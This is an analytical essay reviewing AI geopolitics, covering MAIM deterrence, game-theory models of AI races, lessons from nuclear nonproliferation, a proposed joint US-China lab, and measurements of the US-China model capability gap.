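*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes to turn this fear into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through superintelligence would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by strikes on data centres. If every major power expected this, none would have much to gain from making such a bid.

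The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power deters by promising to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat therefore works even if the victim can't tell who sabotaged its project. Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI develops its own successors without human researchers. They think states could carry out the threat today, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

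In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into an enormous one. This is the accelerating case of the growth models, so the need for MAIM depends on the same uncertain numbers as those models.

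Other critics doubt that a state would know when to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND fear instead that a government acting on poor intelligence would attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would carry this risk, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack anyway, but governments that had come to accept sabotage as normal might act on weaker evidence.

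Rehman and colleagues also ask why the threat would deter anyone, since a state loses its project whether it gives up or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a determined state might race anyway. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. Slowing the leader in this way could be enough for a follower that only wants to avoid being locked out. Sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would also wipe out a six-month lead, even if the leader's project survived.

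Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about what happens if sabotage stops working. AI might guard data centres so well that only missiles could threaten them, and a government that misjudged what a data centre contained might fire on a nuclear power. Cyberattacks are a doubtful substitute, since few have done great damage even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because developers will eventually be able to move beyond today's frontier without large data centres. They still think deterrence deserves study, because an unrestrained race might carry just as much risk of nuclear war.

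MAIM would protect only countries that could carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to make losing the AI race less frightening. Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. According to another RAND analysis, a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it was even modestly better at withstanding the accidents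 and disruption AI caused.

### How the winner's advantage changes the best choice

How much a state should risk to avoid losing an AI race depends on how much worse off the loser would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this as a game between two states. Each can race towards superintelligence, or pause to make its work as safe as possible. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1 and does as well as the winner when W is 0.

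If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that humans lose control of its AI, and both states then get −C. The expected payoff for each state is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own AI stays under control if the state wins, and r is the same chance for its rival's AI if the rival wins. Both are 1 after a pause and 0.85 after a race.

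Suppose the two states are equally capable and losing control would be as bad as a safe win would be good, so C = 1. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. The formula gives these payoffs:

| W | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races | Best choice |
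|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When the winner takes everything, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would be better off if they paused. When W is 0.5, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too, so the problem becomes one of trust. The incentives change at W of about 0.77 and 0.20.

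With these settings, a state should match a rival's pause if C is at least 5.2 × W × q − 1, where C is the harm from a catastrophe, W is the size of the prize, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It should pause even against a racing rival if C is at least 19.7 × W × q − 1. If the prize is smaller, pausing is therefore rational even when a catastrophe would do less harm.

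The follower is harder to restrain than the leader. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest and C is 2. If the winner takes everything, the leader does best to pause, but the follower races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Once W falls below about 0.66, the follower also does better to pause.

Nobody has measured W, and the game takes it as given. The game also ends when one state builds superintelligence. If the loser could still build its own, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge it might, it would presumably lose less, and the true W would be smaller. The game may also understate what states give up by pausing. Two states that both pause have the same chances of winning as two that both race, so neither loses anything from a joint pause. A government asked to give up superintelligence for decades would lose more than the game implies.

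Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to open letters, polls, and the safety institutes that governments created from 2023. But Rendall and colleagues say the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument with rough payoffs. On the racers' view, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Because a decisive advantage is less certain than racers assume, the paper lowers the value of racing alone to 3 and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those numbers, a state still does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0), and no worse if its rival holds back. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a state's restraint makes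 its rival less likely to race.

### Whether a leader would want to exclude others

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the hardware for frontier development costs billions of dollars. The companies that build frontier models cover their costs partly by selling access, and a company that depends on this income would find it hard to keep its models to itself.

This motive would weaken if a government paid for the compute, or if the company could earn more by using its AI than by selling it. For example, a company with a huge advantage in drug design might prefer to sell drugs. An AI company could also sell last year's model and keep the newest for its own research, so that customers would get useful AI but not its most advanced.

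A seller that needs revenue can still refuse one rival while serving most of the world. If that rival would have bought a tenth of its output, refusing costs the seller at most a tenth of its revenue, and perhaps nothing if chips are scarce and other customers are waiting. But while several companies have similar models, a company that refuses a customer mostly just loses the sale to a competitor. Excluding a country therefore requires all the leading suppliers to refuse it, which probably takes a government order.

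Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Reassuring the countries left behind

A leader that does not want to harm its rivals still has a reason to convince them of this, since frightened rivals might attack. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. They give two reasons such a promise is hard to believe. AI may make the United States so much stronger that penalties that look severe today no longer matter to it. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or overwhelming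 power tempts the current ones.

The paper then adapts models of how states signal their intentions. Spending money up front is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because an aggressive leader would also pay to avoid an early war and dominate its rivals later. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate rivals can work, but only if it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination. Damage to the country's reputation is probably too small a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have no leverage left.

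An escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable, could create a larger penalty. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the United States might value domination more than the chips, or take them back by force.

Patell and Guest also consider AI that would refuse to help with such an attack. Rivals would have to verify that the United States had no secret models without this restriction, and that the restricted models would not help to build unrestricted successors, but no one can yet do either reliably. More modest steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Patell and Guest expect none of these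 to be enough alone but think several together might be.

Rivals may not need complete reassurance. They can't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent a war. A promise not to threaten their survival might also only have to hold until they caught up. But a leader could keep that promise and still refuse to sell them any chips or models.

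## The comparison with nuclear weapons

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. People on both sides of the argument about AI cite those four years, some as an example of a country briefly holding overwhelming power and others as a lead that rivals soon erased.

### Four years alone with the bomb

By the start of the Second World War, scientists around the world knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. Britain began the first concerted effort to build one and later moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the Soviet Union sped up its project and Britain resumed its own.

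Some influential Americans were willing to give up the monopoly. In March 1946 a government committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international body that would control the raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified version that June. The Soviets would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The Soviet Union proposed a different plan within days, and hopes of a deal were gone by the end of the year. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body the Americans had proposed.

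Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, the US administration had stopped believing in international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A leader in AI that proposed international control of the technology while still ahead could expect the same suspicion.

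Secrecy did not preserve the monopoly either. Hatz also discusses a study by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies had undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Ord argued that an AI project with equally tight security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

The four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give the United States control of the world. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although only the United States had the bomb. Sole possession of the strongest weapon therefore does not automatically bring control over rivals. But the United States did not use its bombs to force the Soviets to give up their nuclear programme, and Niall Ferguson calls American self-restraint in those years striking. The episode therefore doesn't show what a government bent on domination would have achieved in the same period.

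### The bargain that kept most states out

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but today only nine do. According to a 2004 UN report, at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. In a draft paper called *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 for how few have done so.

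The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries, including allies of the superpowers, refused to accept a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unless they got something in exchange. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty only after negotiators added guarantees on civilian technology. Under Article III, IAEA inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons are not building them, but the inspectors must not hamper peaceful nuclear work. Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. The nuclear powers also promised to disarm, but with no deadline.

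Historians and political scientists disagree about how much this trade mattered. Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping the states that renounced the bomb, and that it was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Some statistical studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, similarly criticise President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme for spreading technology and training that some states later used for weapons. But one of the statistical studies finds that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most suppliers helped only countries that had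 joined nonproliferation agreements. Some states also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so the treaty was probably one cause among several.

Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask whether a similar trade could work for AI. The leader would share its lesser discoveries with a follower, and the follower would stop trying to build the most powerful kind of AI. In some cases this deal works when paying the follower would not. A follower that took money and stopped its research would fall further behind each year until it was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the money. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

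When the stakes are high, such a deal also requires the gap between leader and follower to be the right size. A follower that is very far behind has nothing to bargain with, and one that is almost level may prefer to race. In the 1960s, several states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough away to value help with nuclear energy. Boudreaux and colleagues add that by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop the weapon from spreading.

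The United States kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, but a small group of states has kept most others from acquiring them for more than half a century. The group has lasted partly because it asked other states to give up only the weapons. Those states could still use nuclear power and trade with the nuclear states, and some could also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

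### How AI differs from the bomb

Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison proposed using nuclear controls as a model for stopping an AI arms race, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI agency like the IAEA in July 2023. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), a Peking University article that traces this history, has a title that warns of a "nuclear analogy trap". The most important differences are these:

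| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Deterrence and war, with a smaller civilian industry | Most of the economy, as well as war |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Making another copy | Each warhead needs new material | Copying a model is almost free, but running it takes chips |
| How much is enough | An arsenal that can survive an attack and retaliate | No known limit |
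| Early developers | Governments | Mostly private firms |
| What outsiders can count | Tests, missiles and reactors | Some chips and data centres, but not models |

Countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing much prosperity. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the world has about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors, and reactors' share of electricity fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022. A country without a reactor can burn gas instead, but one without AI might fall behind in medicine, software, manufacturing and defence at the same time, so it would have more reason to build or steal its own. AI companies would also lose far more customers by refusing to sell.

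Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects that take great skill and resources to make. They add that more compute makes a more capable model, much as more fissile material makes a bigger explosion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium, and gives the example of a 960-megawatt data centre campus powered by a nuclear plant, both of which outsiders can detect.

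AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* disputes the comparison. Smugglers already get restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse hardware. Nuclear technology, the article argues, depends on raw materials found in only a few places. That overstates the difference, since many countries mine uranium and the hard part is enriching it, which is an industrial skill like chipmaking. A more important difference is that a bomb always needs some minimum amount of fissile material, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling. A chip shortage may therefore only delay a country's AI progress, rather than block it permanently as a shortage of enriched uranium might block a bomb program.

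Open-weight models have no nuclear equivalent. A state can download one without having the chips needed to train it. Hatz notes that even some supporters of chip controls, such as Sastry and colleagues, see downloading as a way around the controls.

AI also lacks the threshold that made the Soviet bomb valuable. Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities after suffering a first strike, it gains little from being able to destroy them twice. Although the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, it could still reach that point. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which a country would have enough AI. A follower that matched the leader's four-year-old models might still lose markets and battles to a leader using its current ones. In this respect, catching up could be harder in AI than it was with the bomb.

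But the lack of a threshold also makes it harder for a leader in AI to shut others out. AI Frontiers points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually. A leader in AI therefore has no single moment of triumph comparable to the first nuclear test. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage.

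Governments paid for nuclear technology in its first decades and kept the engineering secret. Private firms build most AI, and the science is far more public. Zaidi and Dafoe expect firms to keep advancing the technology whatever governments do. A state that wanted a monopoly would therefore have to restrain its own companies as well as its rivals.

Compliance is also harder to check for AI, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Nuclear technology is specialized and its facilities are visible, but military and civilian AI are often identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Dodge and Hochberg describe a model that writes a legal brief in the morning,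 drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design proteins in the evening, without any change that an inspector could see.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, is more hopeful about counting hardware. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so a country could account for how it had used its chips, and inspectors could try to keep the amount of unexplained computing small. This might reveal a secret attempt to train a frontier model, but inspectors would learn much less about what a country did with the models it already had.

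Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States deny China chips, tools and know-how than sign a treaty they expect Beijing to break. They cite estimates that Western control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, in a section they say Claude largely wrote. If those estimates are right, even successful denial would delay China but not create a permanent monopoly.

### Sharing the model and sharing the chips

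In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) base their proposal partly on an economic difference between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that disarmament made economic sense for nuclear powers because money and labour not spent on missiles can go to housing or schools. Giving up frontier AI would bring no such gain, because the models that help an army would also cure diseases and make the country rich. Goldstein and Salib therefore think neither the United States nor China will agree to AI disarmament.

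They also argue that software is a non-rival good, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others. The United States could give China its best model and still have it. A leader could therefore let its rival catch up immediately and at almost no cost, and neither would then have a military advantage from a better model.

A simple promise to share would not be credible, because either country could hide a better model and share a worse one. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the two governments jointly back a single lab, perhaps by merging leading developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek into an "OpenSeek". The governments would put their AI investment into it and hire the best researchers from both countries. The lab would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. As long as no other lab did better, each government would know that it had the best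 AI available.

But a model is useless without chips to run it, and chips are rival goods. A chip running a copy for the US Army cannot run another for a Chinese hospital at the same time. Goldstein and Salib recognise this and call for a roughly equal split of the compute used to run models.

For the United States and China to make equal use of an AI model, American firms would have to give up much of their compute, even if sharing the model itself cost almost nothing. Colin Kahl estimates that American firms have about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent. If so, sharing the model without sharing chips would let American firms run about seven times as many copies as Chinese firms. To give each country 40 percent, American firms would have to hand over about 43 percent of their compute.

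Military and civilian uses of AI also compete for chips, which restores some of the trade-off between guns and butter. A government that used fewer chips for war planning could use more of them for medical research. Limits on military AI could free up chips for civilian uses, even if a ban on frontier models would not. Such limits would be hard to enforce, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give.

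OpenSeek would also need to stay ahead of every private developer and any secret government project. If it succeeded, neither the United States nor China would still have to fear that the other would shut it out. Other countries would depend on whatever OpenSeek's two owners chose to sell them.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Ferguson accepts that the analogy with the bomb is imperfect but thinks the world is entering a period like 1945 to 1949. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson fears that China, expecting a cyberattack it could not stop, might act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and the island's chip factories. He suggests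 that Beijing could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, and so might not need an invasion or a blockade.

Ferguson wants the United States and China to agree on a nonproliferation regime for models as powerful as Mythos. The Soviets did not want to discuss limits on their arsenal until they had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests otherwise, since in 1946 the Soviet Union was the weaker side and refused to let the United States set the terms. China would have little reason to accept limits that preserved an American lead, though it might accept limits that also slowed the United States.

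A monopoly of 6 to 18 months on one model is much shorter than the American monopoly on the bomb. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence. Roggeveen adds that being first to the bomb mattered greatly in the Second World War, but being second, third or fourth may not have mattered so much in the Cold War. Another Lowy Institute article argues that AGI would leave no time for a stalemate like the Cold War's to develop, and that the first country to have it could keep its monopoly almost indefinitely.

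James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI or superintelligence would give its owner that kind of power over a nuclear state. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large army, and an economy big enough to pay for it, to resist a great power. Now it needs only a few nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and reach the enemy's cities. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. In Fearon's view, a rival's enormous AI-driven economy would not change this.

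To escape the threat of retaliation, a leader in AI would have to destroy all of the rival's weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of those that remained. Fearon explains why both would be so difficult:

- A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and destroy them together. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even a very intelligent system would have trouble estimating its chances.
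- The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its routes of attack by tossing a coin. AI can't predict a coin toss if it lacks the necessary information.
- If missile defences improved, the defender could use other means of delivery. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A state could also smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, perhaps along the routes that drug smugglers use.

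Many of these countermeasures do not require advanced AI, so a country that was far behind could still use them. But some would take time, and a rapid intelligence explosion might leave the defender very little time to act. Fearon expects the defender to respond when it sees its deterrent weakening, but he acknowledges that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. He also has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he suspects that there would then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

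Governments may not share his confidence. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

Even if Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would protect a country from conquest but not from losing access to AI, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a refusal to sell them chips and models. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to have ordinary military uses against those countries, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

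### Electricity and industrialisation

Many people who reject the nuclear comparison think AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology. The host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* remarked that nobody really won "the electricity race".

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise has depended more on how widely it uses such technologies than on whether it dominates the fastest-growing new industries, which is the usual explanation. He tests both explanations on Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, America's overtaking of Britain in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. In all three cases, he finds that the evidence supports the importance of widespread use. Countries did well when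 their schools and technical associations trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

If AI follows this pattern, a country could build the best models and still fall behind one that used slightly worse models in every factory and office. Graylin says that China is trying to spread AI widely in this way, and plans to bring it into 70 percent of its industry within four or five years. It may not succeed. In a 2023 paper, Ding found that China was much weaker at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, and concluded that it was far from being a scientific and technological superpower.

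Military effects also tend to arrive slowly. Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity's effects on armed forces were broad and delayed, and came largely through productivity gains outside the military. Militaries backed by a strong electrical industry benefited most. This makes a sudden military victory through AI look less likely, but also suggests that an early industrial lead could grow into a military one.

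The history of industrialisation is less comforting for countries that start late. Britain could not stop the United States and Germany from catching up, but industrial powers ruled much of Asia and Africa for generations. Although no single country had a monopoly on steam engines or electricity, several powers kept colonised peoples down, and those peoples could not simply buy their way to equality. Hundreds of millions of people still have no electricity, even though the technology is well over a century old and nobody keeps it secret.

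Ding's cases also come from periods when followers could buy or copy the important machines and had decades to learn how to use them. They are therefore less informative about a leader that kept its best AI to itself, or about growth too fast for other countries to adapt before the contest was over. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests choosing an analogy according to how AI turns out. Nuclear-style governance might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses little risk, internet-style governance might fit better.

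Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear age is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. The outcome might have been very different with better security at Los Alamos, or with a president willing to attack Moscow in 1948. They recommend learning from how people made decisions along the way and giving less weight to the final outcome. One case is still enough to disprove a claim that something always happens. The American monopoly shows that the first country to get a decisive weapon doesn't have to end up ruling the world, and the small number of nuclear states shows that not every country able to build a powerful weapon will do so. But we can't infer how long a monopoly on AI would last from four years of nuclear monopoly in the 1940s.

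## Measurements of the gap between leading and following models

Researchers can measure how far today's followers trail the leading models, but not how long a future monopoly on AI would last. Since 2023, estimates of the American lead over China have ranged from about six weeks to 14 months. They differ mainly because researchers choose different tests and convert scores into months differently.

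### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the weight in mid-2026. The average also ignores how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not of general ability.

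Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assumes that each model has a single level of capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability a model needs to score 50 percent), and s is the slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that together best fit all the known scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test counts. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The drawback is that a single number can hide differences between skills, so a model that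 is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics can have the same ECI as one that is decent at both.

Arena, a site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, measures which answers people like. That matters to anyone selling a chatbot, but a voter who can't check a proof may prefer an incorrect one because it is presented well.

Some organisations give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead over China at 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where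 the scale starts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 1,543 on a test of office work, a lead of 2 percent. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to 1.2 percent without changing anything about the models.

A lag in months is easier to understand, but it can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. If both improve at constant rates, the backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the leader's rate, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's rate. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year in July 2026 and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, if Moonshot were 8 points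 behind, Anthropic would have passed Moonshot's level 3.8 months earlier, but Moonshot would need seven months to reach Anthropic's.

Most published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking lag is a forecast. Backward-looking figures still require some judgement, because developers release models every few weeks or months and a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Researchers can report the release dates of both models or fit a smooth trend.

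### The estimates since 2023

Since 2023, every model at the frontier on the ECI has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months, using data up to about the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the gap in mid-2025 at less than three months, down from more than a year.

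Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. A follower that improved at that pace would need more than eight months to reach the leaders' current level, even though the leaders were at the follower's level only four months earlier.

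The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them use private tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 and 44 percent on those two, against 79 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5. On three mathematics contests, it scored 96 or 97 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public tests in mind, but the contests were also too easy to separate the best models.

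CAISI also used item response theory, in a simpler form where tasks differ only in difficulty. Its ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

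### Kimi K3 by six measures

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the best American ones at hacking. Both had results to support them:

| Measure | Kimi K3's position in July 2026 |
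|---|---|
| 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose | Beat Fable 5 on 12, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 |
| Arena votes on website code | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months behind |
| ECI, as scaling01 estimated it | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

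Moonshot's list included no tests of hacking or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did best at building web pages and other programming work, where it was near the frontier.

Epoch had not published a full ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the available results and got 155.5. That falls between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, which gives the lag in the table. The lag is less certain than this comparison suggests, because the 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. By Epoch's ratings, American models passed those two levels in December 2025 and April 2026, so Kimi K3 could have been anywhere from three to seven months behind.

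If the trends that scaling01 fitted in July continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI.

None of these lags account for cost or speed. Kimi K3 needed nearly an hour per task on Artificial Analysis's test of office work and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, which is a disadvantage for a country with few chips. But CAISI found another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

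### Whether a follower has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview did not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 was far below its level. Only a forward-looking lag reflects such a jump.

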